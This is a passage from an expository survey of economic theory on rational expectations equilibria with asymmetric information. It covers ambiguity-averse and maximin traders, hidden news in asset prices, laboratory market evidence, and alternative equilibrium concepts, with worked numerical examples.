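| "a", if the trades for a go ahead whenever "a" meets "c" | 4.85 | 4.85 | 4.85 |

Under the new rule, honest reports also give the best guarantee in every other situation. If Trader 1 has seen "a or b", for example, she guarantees herself 4 by reporting this and 2.93 by claiming c. Honest reporting is then the only maximin equilibrium, and it produces the REE trades in every state, so a game can produce this REE if its players are cautious enough about each other.

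Trader 2 reports honestly only because she fears that Trader 1 will report "c" in state a, which Trader 1 never does. If she expected an honest report, she would lie, because lying would give her 5.29 instead of 4.85. She could learn to expect one by playing the game a few times. Radner's traders learned the price function from experience, so it is odd to assume that players in this game don't learn what others usually report.

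Guo and Yannelis point to this difference in *Full implementation under ambiguity*. Players in Liu's game fear the others' worst strategies as well as their worst information. In Guo and Yannelis's concept, the ambiguous equilibrium, players are unsure what the others know but correctly anticipate their strategies. A game can then implement an allocation only if the allocation is incentive compatible, and the REE with the hidden cheeses isn't.

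### What the theorems cover

In 2017, de Castro, Liu and Yannelis extended the results on maximin equilibria to allocations that are efficient by the maximin standard before anyone has information and leave no trader worse off than with her endowment. With one good per state, some game implements each of these allocations. With several goods, they prove this only if the economy meets at least one of three further conditions, and show that implementation can fail if it meets none.

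Maximin REE aren't always efficient by this standard. Liu (2015) gives a counterexample in *A note on the efficiency of rational expectations*, and the economy with the hidden cheeses is another. If Trader 1 consumes (4.5, 4.5) and Trader 2 consumes (3.5, 3.5) in state b, instead of (4, 4) each, Trader 1's guarantee when she sees "a or b" rises from 4 to 4.5. Trader 2's guarantee when she sees "b or c" stays at 3.40, because c is her worse state. The 2017 theorems therefore don't cover this REE, and showing that a game produces it requires a separate argument, such as the one with the changed rule.

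These theorems show only that a game has a suitable equilibrium, and it may have unsuitable ones too. Guo and Yannelis require every equilibrium of the game to produce an acceptable outcome. Besides incentive compatibility, this takes monotonicity, which means that whenever the players coordinate on lies that lead to an unacceptable outcome, at least one must gain by exposing the others. They also assume that the designer can threaten an outcome that everyone likes less than any acceptable one, such as confiscating all the endowments. If traders are completely ignorant about each other's information and know their own tastes, these conditions hold for the set of allocations that are maximin efficient and leave no one worse off than with her endowment. With Bayesian traders, a game generally can't implement the corresponding set.

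*Mixed strategy implementation under ambiguity* (Liu and Yannelis, 2021) extends the 2017 results to players who can randomise their reports. Liu's 2016 talk on the same subject, *Maxmin Implementation through Mixed Equilibria*, gave necessary and sufficient conditions, but only for three or more players.

In a further paper, *Persuasion in an asymmetric information economy* (2021), Liu and Yannelis consider where maximin traders come from. They add a designer who can persuade traders to adopt worst-case preferences, and show that more of the efficient allocations that everyone would accept then become incentive compatible. This defends the maximin rule as a useful convention for a group that has to trust its members' reports, which is more plausible than the claim that people reason this way unprompted. But the designer would still have to persuade Trader 2 to fear a report that Trader 1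 never makes.

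## Asset markets with ambiguity-averse traders who are not wholly ignorant

A designer who wants traders to treat the odds as completely unknown may have to persuade them to do so. Gilboa and Schmeidler's general rule doesn't require this, since a trader may consider a limited set of probabilities. Scott Condie and Jayant Ganguli studied such traders in Radner's asset market in two 2011 papers, one on equilibria in which prices reveal all private information and one on equilibria in which they don't.

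De Castro and colleagues note that these papers, unlike their own, keep Radner's signals about the odds of an asset's payoffs. Everyone sees the payoff in the end, so a contract that depends on it is easy to enforce. A trader chooses a single portfolio for all the signals she can't tell apart, so nobody has to deliver different bundles to someone who can't check them.

### Prices at which a trader takes no position

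Suppose an asset pays either 0 or 1, and a trader thinks the chance of 1 is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. The price is 0.5. The worst case is a chance of 0.4 if she buys a unit and 0.6 if she sells a unit she doesn't own. Either way, her expected loss in the worst case is 0.1. So she doesn't trade, and the same is true at every price between 0.4 and 0.6. A Bayesian who puts the chance at 0.5 refrains from trading only when the price is exactly 0.5.

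James Dow and Sérgio Werlang described in 1992 how an ambiguity-averse trader may choose neither to buy nor to sell an asset over a range of prices. This range comes from a kink in her utility, because she judges a small purchase by the lowest probability in her set and a small sale by the highest.

Other models of ambiguity, called "smooth" models, have no kink. In these, a trader averages over the probabilities she thinks possible and gives extra weight to the bad ones, instead of looking only at the worst. *Ambiguity and Asset Markets* (Epstein and Schneider, 2010) contrasts the two kinds of model; portfolios adjust gradually in the smooth ones. The results below on hidden news depend on the kink.

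### News that never reaches the price

In Radner's first example, each trader owns one unit of each of two assets and puts a weight on the first. Let the first asset pay 1 if some event happens and the second pay 1 if it doesn't. A trader's weight is then the probability she assigns to the event, and a trader who keeps one unit of each has no position on the event, because she gets 1 either way.

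Trader 1 sees news that is equally likely to be good or bad, and she is unsure how much weight to give it. Trader 2 is Bayesian and sees only the price.

| | Good news | Bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Trader 1's range for the chance | 0.45 to 0.65 | 0.35 to 0.55 |
| Trader 2's chance, if she knows the news | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Trader 2's chance, if she doesn't | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Price in the fully revealing REE | 0.55 | 0.45 |
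| Price in the non-revealing REE | 0.50 | 0.50 |

At a price of 0.50, Trader 1 takes no position whatever her news is, because 0.50 is inside both of her ranges. Trader 2 learns nothing from the price and doesn't want to trade either, so the market clears. If Trader 2 expects prices of 0.55 and 0.45, those expectations are also correct. The economy therefore has two equilibria, and in one of them Trader 1's news has no effect on the price or on trades.

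If Trader 1 were Bayesian, with chances of 0.55 and 0.45, only the revealing equilibrium would exist. In Radner's two-by-two table, a non-revealing equilibrium requires the informed trader to have exactly the same weight in both states. In this example, the price only has to fall between 0.45 and 0.55, where the two ranges overlap. If Trader 2's chance after good news rises from 0.55 to 0.57, the non-revealing price becomes 0.51 and Trader 1 still stays out.

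Condie and Ganguli (2011), in *Ambiguity and Rational Expectations Equilibria*, prove that general exchange economies can have equilibria that reveal only part of the information. These equilibria survive small changes, and the economies that have them form a set of positive measure. The result does not require noise in the supply, normal distributions or a special utility function.

A trader who starts with a share has to sell it to end up with no position. Suppose each trader starts with 20 in cash and one share that pays 0 or 1, and both have logarithmic utility. If Trader 1 sells her share, Trader 2 holds both and wants compensation for the extra risk, so the non-revealing price is 0.476 instead of 0.50. That price is still inside both of Trader 1's ranges, so she sells whatever the news. At the same price, a Bayesian Trader 1 would want to hold 6.1 shares after good news and be short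 2.1 after bad news, which would reveal the news.

The non-revealing equilibrium disappears if the compensation is too large. If each trader starts with three shares, Trader 2 will hold all six only at a price of 0.431. After good news, Trader 1 would rather keep some shares than sell at that price, so her orders depend on the news. News stays hidden only if the uninformed require less compensation to take over the informed traders' shares than the informed would require to keep some.

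### What hidden news does to the price

Condie and Ganguli (2017), in *The pricing effects of ambiguous private information*, work out the consequences in a market with a normally distributed payoff. Informed traders see a signal equal to the payoff plus an error, which they suspect is biased, though they don't know in which direction. Uninformed traders think the error is unbiased. Condie and Ganguli don't claim that such differences in belief are common, but even a small group of ambiguity-averse traders can keep its private information out of the price.

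For example, suppose the payoff has mean 10 and variance 1 before the signal, and the signal's error also has variance 1. There is one share per trader, and risk aversion is 1. A tenth of the traders see the signal and think its bias could be as much as 2.5 either way. In one equilibrium, the price reveals every signal except those between 9 and 11.

| Signal | 8.99 | 9.01 | 10 | 10.99 | 11.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
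| Price, if the signal is always revealed | 8.94 | 8.95 | 9.44 | 9.94 | 9.95 |
| Price, if signals from 9 to 11 are hidden | 8.94 | 9.36 | 9.36 | 9.36 | 9.95 |

Informed traders hold no shares at any signal, so uninformed traders hold 1.11 each. At a signal of 10, the price is 0.08 lower when the signal is hidden, because the uninformed don't know which signal between 9 and 11 occurred and want to be paid for that uncertainty as well. The price doesn't react to most changes in moderate news, but it jumps by about 0.4 when the signal moves from 8.99 to 9.01. An outsider would therefore see long calm periods and sudden large price moves on trivial news.

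Condie and Ganguli add public news, which changes the range of private news that stays hidden. As a result, good public news can lower the price and bad public news can raise it.

A weakness of the theory is that the definition of an REE doesn't determine which equilibrium to expect. In the market above, the price that always reveals the signal is also self-fulfilling, and so is one that hides a narrower range of signals, such as those from 9.5 to 10.5.

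### Fully revealing equilibria for almost all beliefs

These examples are typical in having a revealing equilibrium. *Informational efficiency with ambiguous information* (Condie and Ganguli, 2011) extends Radner's theorem to markets where some traders are ambiguity averse. It assumes that there are finitely many signals and that traders can buy a separate claim on each possible payoff. Under these assumptions, a fully revealing REE exists for all beliefs outside a set of measure zero.

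They describe an ambiguity-averse trader's beliefs by a lower bound on the chance of each payoff. The trader whose range is 0.4 to 0.6 has a lower bound of 0.4 on a payoff of 1 and 0.4 on a payoff of 0. (Formally, her set of probabilities is the core of a convex capacity.) Every probability she considers is positive, so she takes every payoff into account, whereas a completely ignorant trader considers only the worst.

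The proof counts equations and unknown prices, as Radner's does. But Radner used calculus, and a trader with a no-trade range doesn't have smooth demand. As the price falls, her demand stays flat until 0.4 and then starts to rise, so it has no derivative there. Condie and Ganguli instead use the weaker property that her demand never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in price, which is enough for a version of the implicit function theorem that allows kinks.

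Condie and Ganguli's proof also needs at least one Bayesian trader. It holds the cautious traders' beliefs fixed and varies hers. If she thinks a payoff slightly more likely, she buys more of the claim on it, so small changes in her beliefs can move total demand in every direction. This makes the equations independent. The method doesn't cover every set of probabilities that Gilboa and Schmeidler allow, because for some of them demand can change faster than the proof permits. Condie and Ganguli expect the result to hold for those sets too, but leave the proof to later work.

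Existence in almost all cases still allows exceptions. The two traders who each start with one unit of each asset can provide one. Suppose Trader 1's range of chances is 0.2 to 0.4 in state 1 and 0.5 to 0.7 in state 2, while Trader 2's chance is 0.55 in state 1 and 0.45 in state 2. When both know the state, Trader 1 sells in state 1 as if the chance were 0.4 and buys in state 2 as if it were 0.5. The price is the average of the two traders' chances, which is 0.475 in both states, so it can't reveal the state. If Trader 2 doesn't know the state, she uses 0.5, and the price is 0.45 in state 1 and 0.50 in state 2, which does reveal it. There is therefore no REE, as in Radner's exceptional case.

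Raising Trader 2's chance in state 1 from 0.55 to 0.57 restores an equilibrium, just as a small change did with Bayesian traders. But the failure at 0.55 shows that this approach can't guarantee an equilibrium in every case, as de Castro and colleagues' does. Their result comes from dropping measurability, while Condie and Ganguli's traders still hold the same portfolio whenever they have the same information.

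The two 2011 papers are compatible, because the same economy can have both a revealing and a partially revealing equilibrium. In Radner's market with a finite number of signals, a theorist could expect prices to reveal everything, apart from coincidences. If even one trader with private news is ambiguity-averse, prices may not reveal everything, even without a coincidence.

### Paying for news that the price already reveals

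So far the ambiguity-averse traders have been the informed ones. Tallon's *Asymmetric Information, Nonadditive Expected Utility, and the Information Revealed by Prices* (1998) makes the uninformed trader ambiguity averse instead. This trader can work out the news from the price, but may trust that inference less than she would trust the news itself.

Suppose the price is 0.50 when the news is good and something else when it's bad. A trader who has seen the good news herself puts the chance of a payoff at 0.55. One who has only inferred it from the price thinks the chance is between 0.45 and 0.65. The first trader buys, and with logarithmic utility and no initial position the opportunity is worth about 0.5% of her wealth. The second doesn't trade, so she would pay up to that much to see for herself the news she has already inferred from the price.

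This weakens the Grossman–Stiglitz paradox but also changes what "fully revealing" means. Tallon's trader still has doubts after working out the news, so the fully revealing equilibrium in his model, unlike that of de Castro and colleagues, can differ from the equilibrium in which everyone sees the news.

Mele and Sangiorgi (2015) also study traders who can buy information, in a market with noise. Part of the asset's payoff has an unknown mean, which a trader can pay to learn. They explain the value of learning it with an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. A bet that pays if the ball drawn isn't red has a two-thirds chance of winning, whatever the proportions. If someone then announces that the ball isn't black, the bet wins only if the ball is yellow, and the chance of that could be anything from 0 to two thirds. Someone who knows the proportions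 can calculate this chance, so the announcement makes that knowledge valuable.

In the market, the price takes the place of the announcement. The more informed traders there are, the more news the price contains, and the harder it is for an uninformed trader who doesn't know the mean to interpret it. Buying information can therefore become more attractive as more people buy it, the reverse of what happens in Grossman and Stiglitz's model. The market can then have several equilibria with different numbers of informed traders, and a small change in ambiguity can move it from one to another and cause a large swing in the price.

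Han Ozsoylev and Jan Werner found a related effect on liquidity in 2011. Their informed trader is Bayesian, their uninformed trader is ambiguity averse, and noise keeps the price from revealing everything. When the uninformed trader stays out, the market becomes illiquid, and small shocks to news or supply move the price a lot. Part of the reason is that fewer traders are left to absorb a shock. Suppose two traders each buy one more unit for every point the price falls. An extra unit of supply then lowers the price by half a point, or by a full point if one of them stays out.

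Philipp Illeditsch's *Ambiguous Information, Portfolio Inertia, and Excess Volatility* (2010) gets a similar result without private information. Investors in the model receive news that is hard to link to an asset's value. After surprising news, they may not react to price changes, even though trading costs nothing.

None of these models explains why the range of probabilities survives. Radner's traders know the price function because they have watched the market for a long time, so they might be expected to have learned the odds as well. In Wada's (2025) *Endogenous Ambiguity in Nonlinear Macro-Finance Models*, financial intermediaries know the price functions and use them to build several models of the economy, which all match observed asset prices but imply different future returns. They can't tell from prices which model is right, and they act on the worst one. This makes them surprisingly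 optimistic, because they overestimate the intermediaries' total capital until a crisis begins. Wada finds that this fits several patterns in surveys of expectations. His account suits markets where crises are rare better than it suits an asset that pays 0 or 1 every day, whose odds anyone could learn by counting outcomes.

### Evidence from laboratory markets

Bossaerts, Ghirardato and colleagues (2010), in *Ambiguity in Asset Markets*, tested whether people refuse to take ambiguous positions over a range of prices. They ran experimental markets based on Ellsberg's urns, in which people traded securities that paid out according to the colour of a ball. The ball could be one of three colours, and when there was ambiguity the traders knew the chance of only one.

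Suppose red has a known chance of one third, and a trader is sure only that green and blue each have a chance of at least 0.1. She can avoid ambiguity by holding equal numbers of green and blue securities. If she has logarithmic utility, she holds equal numbers as long as neither security costs more than about 5.7 times as much as the other. A Bayesian with the same utility who thinks green and blue equally likely does so only if the two cost the same.

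The cautious traders affect prices even when they don't respond to them. Suppose ten traders with equal endowments share 120 green and 80 blue securities. If all of them are Bayesians who think the two colours equally likely, blue costs 1.5 times as much as green. If five of them instead insist on holding equal numbers of the two colours, each of those five ends up with about 9 green and 9 blue, leaving about 74 green and 34 blue for the other five. Blue then costs about 2.2 times as much as green.

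Bossaerts and colleagues predicted three effects. Traders' portfolios should differ in ways that attitudes to risk can't explain. The ratio of a security's price to its probability should vary more widely than it would with known odds, and the ranking of securities by that ratio should sometimes differ too. Their experiments confirmed all three. The results also contradict the argument that people with unusual attitudes don't matter because others set the price, since the others have to bear the risk that the cautious traders refuse.

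A portfolio experiment by David Ahn, Syngjoo Choi, Douglas Gale and Shachar Kariv gives similar evidence. Subjects chose alone among three such securities, again knowing the chance of a payoff for only one. Their choices varied widely, but they tended strongly to buy equal amounts of the two ambiguous securities, which a model with a kink explains more easily than a smooth one. Condie and Ganguli cite both experiments in support of the preferences they assume.

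Neither experiment gave some people private news, so neither tests whether prices reveal it. Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) come closer, with a prediction market in which traders hold different pieces of information and an uninformed market maker sets the first price. Earlier work had shown that the prices of certain securities, called separable, eventually reflect everybody's information if the traders are Bayesian. Galanis and colleagues prove that this can fail if some traders have imprecise beliefs and are ambiguity averse, and that the result can depend on the market maker's starting price. No-trade ranges would lead one to expect this, because a trader has no reason to correct a price inside her range. Their experiment confirmed both findings. They also define a stricter class of securities whose prices reflect all the information even with such traders, so the design of the asset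 matters as well as the traders' attitudes.

In *Cognitive biases, ambiguity aversion and asset pricing in financial markets*, Asparouhova, Bossaerts and colleagues study people who have the same information but reason about it differently. When some of them see prices that they can't reconcile with their own reasoning, they abandon that reasoning, and it no longer influences the price. Their experiments support this account. This offers only limited support for Radner's theory, because his traders also change their minds when they see a price, but they know exactly what to conclude from it.

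The evidence on public news is less favourable to the theory. Illeditsch, Ganguli and Condie, in *Information Inertia*, argue that investors who dislike both risk and ambiguity don't always respond to news that is worse than expected, so the stock price fails to reflect some of it. But when Corgnet, Kujal and Porter, in *Reaction to Public Information in Markets*, revealed information about an asset's dividend to laboratory traders in stages, prices moved as the news implied, regardless of how ambiguous the dividend was or how experienced the traders were. No-trade ranges are less likely to keep public news out of the price, because everyone sees the news and a few traders without such a range may be enough to move the price. When private news reaches only ambiguity-averse traders, no one else can trade on it.

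## Three other repairs: private forecasts, lists of bundles and very many traders

Condie and Ganguli's ambiguity-averse traders still learn from prices, so a coincidence can still leave their markets without an equilibrium. In Balder and Yannelis's Bayesian–Walrasian equilibrium, traders don't learn from prices. Each trader knows which group of her partition has occurred, and she estimates the price as its average over the states in that group, weighted by their probabilities. She then orders the best bundle she could afford at this estimated price, rather than at the actual one.

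In Radner's concept, Trader 2's demand in Kreps's economy jumps when the prices in the two states become equal. Here traders use an average price instead of the actual one, and the average changes continuously with the prices. Balder and Yannelis can therefore prove that an equilibrium exists whenever traders own some of every good and have continuous, concave utility functions.

Their equilibrium requires only that no good with a positive price be less scarce than another good, where scarcity means demand minus supply, so supply need not equal demand in every state. If all prices are positive, every good is short, or left over, by the same amount. The solution for Kreps's economy, with prices that add up to 1, is as follows.

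| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual prices of x and y | 0.408, 0.592 | 0.577, 0.423 |
| Trader 2's estimate | 0.493, 0.507 | 0.493, 0.507 |
| Trader 1's bundle | (1.449, 1.535) | (1.464, 1.550) |
| Trader 2's bundle | (1.544, 1.458) | (1.544, 1.458) |
| Total demand for each good (supply is 3) | 2.993 | 3.007 |

In state 1, the traders leave 0.007 units of each good unclaimed. In state 2, they order 0.007 units more than there are, and the definition doesn't specify who gets less than they ordered. Trader 2 also can't pay for her bundle in state 2, because it costs 1.507 and her endowment is worth 1.5. The errors cancel out on average, and Balder and Yannelis prove that the largest excess demand, averaged over the states, is never above zero.

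The error of 0.007 is tiny next to the supply of 3 units, but it is about a sixth of the 0.044 units of x that Trader 2 buys, for which she gives 0.042 units of y. The economy now has an equilibrium, but each trader's expected utility rises by only about 0.0006, less than 1% of the 0.085 gain if both knew the state. As in the private core, Trader 2 must get the same bundle in both states, which leaves the two almost nothing to trade.

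Trader 2 also ignores useful information, since the price of x differs between the states. Like Dutta and Morris, Balder and Yannelis object that Radner's traders need to know too much about everyone else. The trader in their model needs to know only the average price for each group of states in her partition. She could work this out from past prices, but if she kept a record of them she would soon notice the pattern.

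Letting her see the price without drawing conclusions from it doesn't help, because she would then order more x at the low price than at the high one, although her private information is the same in both states. Balder and Yannelis note that Kreps's economy still has no equilibrium if she must consume the same bundle whenever her private information is the same.

If every trader forecasts the price perfectly, or if everyone has the same information, markets do clear exactly. De Castro and colleagues summarise the result as existence for traders who predict prices correctly, but correct predictions are needed only for market clearing, not for the existence theorem. In Kreps's economy, Trader 2 could predict correctly only if the price were the same in both states, and no such price clears the market.

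Balder and Yannelis conjecture that repetition would solve the problem, because traders would refine their information after each round until they all had the same information. This would work in Kreps's economy if the state stayed the same, because the first price reveals it. If a new state is drawn each round, Trader 2 again has to learn from a price difference that disappears when she acts on it. Balder and Yannelis leave open whether traders would report honestly and whether a game could produce their equilibrium.

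### A blue bicycle or a red one

In Balder and Yannelis's model, traders must still consume the same bundle in states they can't tell apart. Correia da Silva's *Essays on General Equilibrium with Asymmetric Information* (2005) drops that rule. Suppose a seller tosses a coin that the buyer can't see. A promise of a bicycle if the coin lands heads is worthless, because the seller can always claim tails. A promise of a blue bicycle for heads and a red one for tails at least guarantees a bicycle. Traders may therefore contract for a list of bundles, and the market delivers one of them.

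In one of Correia da Silva's examples, one trader has two sandwiches, either both ham or both cheese, and the other has two juices, either both orange or both apple. Each sees only her own goods and needs both food and drink, but doesn't mind which kind of sandwich or juice she gets. If each must consume the same bundle in states she can't tell apart, they can't trade, because nobody can promise orange juice in a state where there is only apple. With lists, they can swap "a ham or cheese sandwich" for "an orange or apple juice", and each ends up with a sandwich and a juice.

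A list needs a value before anyone can choose between lists. Correia da Silva's traders are "prudent", meaning that they count on the worst bundle in the list. A seller who promises a bicycle or a car can keep the promise by always delivering the bicycle. Two assumptions lead to this rule:

- replacing a bundle in the list with one the trader likes at least as much never makes the list worse
- adding a bundle that contains another bundle in the list and something extra doesn't make the list better, because the seller can go on delivering the smaller one.

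A prudent trader weights the worst utility in each group of her partition by the group's probability, as the maximin Trader 1 did before the harvest in the grain economy. Correia da Silva's rule therefore resembles the preferences that de Castro and colleagues later used. Correia-da-Silva and Hervés-Beloso (2006) add in *Prudent Expectations Equilibrium in Economies with Uncertain Delivery* that such traders don't need complete information about which states are possible.

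Traders sign contracts before anyone has private information, as in Radner's 1968 model but unlike in a maximin REE. Each trader has a single budget for all the states. Prices can't reveal private information, because nobody has any yet. This is the standard Arrow-Debreu market model with unusual utility functions, so an equilibrium exists under the usual assumptions.

The single budget also leads a prudent trader to cut back the better bundle on her list and spend the savings on improving the worse one. When all prices are positive, she therefore ends up with the same utility in all the states she can't tell apart, and nobody can harm her by delivering the wrong bundle from her list. In the maximin REE of Kreps's economy, by contrast, Trader 2 ends up better off in state 1 than in state 2, because she can't spend money saved in state 1 on her bundle in state 2. But Correia da Silva assumes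 that a trader's tastes are the same in all the states she can't tell apart, which rules out Kreps's Trader 2.

The gains from lists can be large. In another of Correia da Silva's examples, utility is 10√x + y and each trader always has 100 units of y. In state 1, Trader 1 has 199 units of x and Trader 2 has 1. In state 3 these amounts are reversed, and in state 2 each trader has 1 unit of x. State 2 has probability 1/500, and the other two states are equally likely. Each trader sees only her own endowment.

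If a trader must receive the same bundle in states she can't tell apart, the rare state 2 prevents all trade. When she has only 1 unit of x, she can't rule out state 2, where there are only 2 units in total, so no one can promise her many more. With lists, a trader who has 199 units of x gives the other trader 99 of them for 90 units of y. The buyer ends up with (100, 10) if this trade happens and (1, 100) if it doesn't, and both bundles give her a utility of 110. Each trader's expected utility rises from 175 to 200.

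With a single good, equal utility means equal consumption, so lists of bundles add less than they do with several goods. In the grain economy, they only save the grain wasted under Radner's 1968 contract.

Prudence isn't always realistic, because a seller prefers to deliver the cheapest bundle, and Correia da Silva acknowledges that this may not be the one the buyer likes least. The two bundles are the same if the buyer can resell whatever she receives, since she then cares only about its market value.

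### When prices take the place of proof

Later papers by Correia-da-Silva and Hervés-Beloso changed how traders judge a list. In *Subjective expectations equilibrium in economies with uncertain delivery* (2008), traders have their own beliefs about which bundle will arrive. In *General equilibrium with private state verification*, they find that a list costs as much as its cheapest bundle, which is also the one the market delivers. *General equilibrium in economies with uncertain delivery* (2012) proves that an equilibrium exists if at least one trader can verify each state, and that it satisfies a version of coalitional incentive compatibility. De Castro and colleagues point to an example from this work that has no equilibrium with lists but has one under their own definition.

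Correia-da-Silva and Hervés-Beloso (2012), in *Irrelevance of private information in two-period economies with more goods than states*, let traders trade again after delivery. Insurance firms sell the contracts, and a trader who can't prove which state has occurred must accept whichever of her contracted bundles is cheapest. She can often still insure herself fully.

Suppose a loaf costs 1 and a cheese 2 in state 1, and the prices are reversed in state 2. A trader who can't prove the state wants a contract that pays 0 in state 1 and 6 in state 2. If the contract paid in money, the firm selling it would always claim that state 1 had occurred, so the contract specifies goods.

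| Contracted delivery | Value at state 1 prices | Value at state 2 prices |
|---|---|---|
| In state 1: the trader gets 4 loaves and gives up 2 cheeses | 0 | 6 |
| In state 2: the trader gets 2 loaves and 2 cheeses | 6 | 6 |

In state 1 the firm makes the first delivery, which costs it nothing. In state 2 both deliveries cost 6, so it has no reason to make the wrong one. The trader therefore gets her insurance without having to prove which state occurred.

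Correia-da-Silva and Hervés-Beloso prove that if there are at least as many goods as states, such contracts almost always exist and, when they do, the full-information equilibria are also equilibria here. The contracts fail when prices in the two states are proportional, because the bundle that is cheaper in one state is also cheaper in the other, so the firm always delivers it.

They give an example in which prices are proportional if traders can insure themselves and not proportional if they can't. This economy has no equilibrium, for the same reason as Kreps's, even though its traders don't use prices as information. (Correia-da-Silva and Hervés-Beloso assume that a trader can't use prices in court to prove which state has occurred.) So Kreps's circle doesn't require traders to learn from prices. It can arise whenever a trader's options depend on whether prices differ between states. In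 Kreps's economy a trader learns from the difference what to order, and here the difference leads the insurance firm to deliver what it promised.

### Counting signals

Sun, Wu and Yannelis (2012), in *Existence, incentive compatibility and efficiency of the rational expectations equilibrium*, assume a continuum of traders, so that each one is negligible. A "macro state", such as a boom or a slump, affects everyone. Each trader also receives a private signal, and the signals are independent given the macro state.

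Suppose a trader gets a good signal with probability 60% in a boom and 40% in a slump. Among ten traders, fewer than five get a good signal in about 17% of booms, so the number of good signals doesn't reliably identify the macro state. Among a thousand traders, the share of good signals in a boom is between 57% and 63% about 95% of the time. With a continuum of traders, the law of large numbers makes the share exactly 60% in a boom and 40% in a slump, with probability one. The share then reveals the macro state, and no single trader can change the share, whereas one trader in ten can move it by ten percentage points and one in a thousand by a tenth of a point.

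Sun and colleagues therefore have traders report their signals to a centre or a computer, which announces the share of each signal to everyone. Each trader combines these shares with her own signal and the price. They call the result an REE with aggregate signals and prove that one always exists in their model. It is efficient in the sense that no other allocation gives almost every trader a higher expected utility, given what she knows. They prove existence by finding an ordinary market equilibrium for each macro state and putting these equilibria together. If prices are equal in two macro states, traders can still tell from the announced shares which one has occurred.

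The existence result therefore depends on the announcement. If Kreps's economy has a continuum of traders of each type and the computer announces the informed traders' signals, everyone knows the state and the market clears at a price of 1 in both states. Without the announcement, the original contradiction returns, as it did with a thousand copies of each trader.

For the ordinary Bayesian REE, Sun and colleagues need a further condition. Any one of these is enough:

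- the equilibrium price is different in every macro state
- there is only one macro state, in which case the price is constant
- each trader's utility is strictly concave and depends only on her own signal.

The last condition resembles the one under which de Castro and colleagues find a Bayesian REE, namely that each trader's tastes vary only with what that trader can observe. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that an efficient REE then exists even with a finite number of traders. With a continuum of traders, the equilibrium also gives no trader a reason to misreport private information.

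A lie like the one about the hidden cheeses gains a trader nothing here, because her report affects neither the price nor the announced shares. Telling the truth gains her nothing either, so she is indifferent, like the maximin trader who could claim a failed harvest. If reporting took any effort, no trader would have a reason to report, and the computer would have no reports to count.

Having many traders doesn't by itself guarantee that they report their signals honestly. In a separate note, Sun and colleagues construct an economy with a continuum of traders, independent signals and effectively one macro state, and find an REE in which every trader has an incentive to misreport. This is possible because the definition of an REE lets the price depend on individual signals even when they have no effect on total supply or demand. For example, if two prices would each clear the market, a rule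 that chose between them according to one trader's report would still give an REE, and that trader would report whatever led to the price she preferred. Sun and colleagues therefore restrict attention to equilibria in which the price depends only on the macro state, and prove that one exists.

The assumption of independent signals still allows many traders to read the same newspaper, because what it printed can count as part of the macro state. But there must be finitely many macro states, and each must produce different shares of signals. If one half of the traders get good signals in a boom and the other half in a slump, the share of good signals is 50% either way and doesn't distinguish a boom from a slump. The model also leaves out an insider who alone knows something important, such as a director who knows that her company is about to fail. Her signal doesn't affect the shares, however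 much it matters to everyone else. Balder and Yannelis similarly note, for approximate equilibria, that one trader's private information may never become negligible as the number of traders grows.

| Proposal | What it changes | What traders learn from when they trade | Kreps's economy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balder and Yannelis | Forecasts: an estimated price replaces the actual one | Private information only | An equilibrium with almost no trade | Markets clear only on average |
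| Correia-da-Silva and Hervés-Beloso (prudent version) | Delivery: a list replaces a single bundle | Nothing, since they trade before private information arrives | Not covered, because Trader 2's tastes vary with a state she can't see | Prices inform nobody |
| Sun and colleagues | Number of traders, plus a public count of signals | Their own signal, the price and the count | Full-information trades at a price of 1 | Someone must collect the reports, and no insider can matter |
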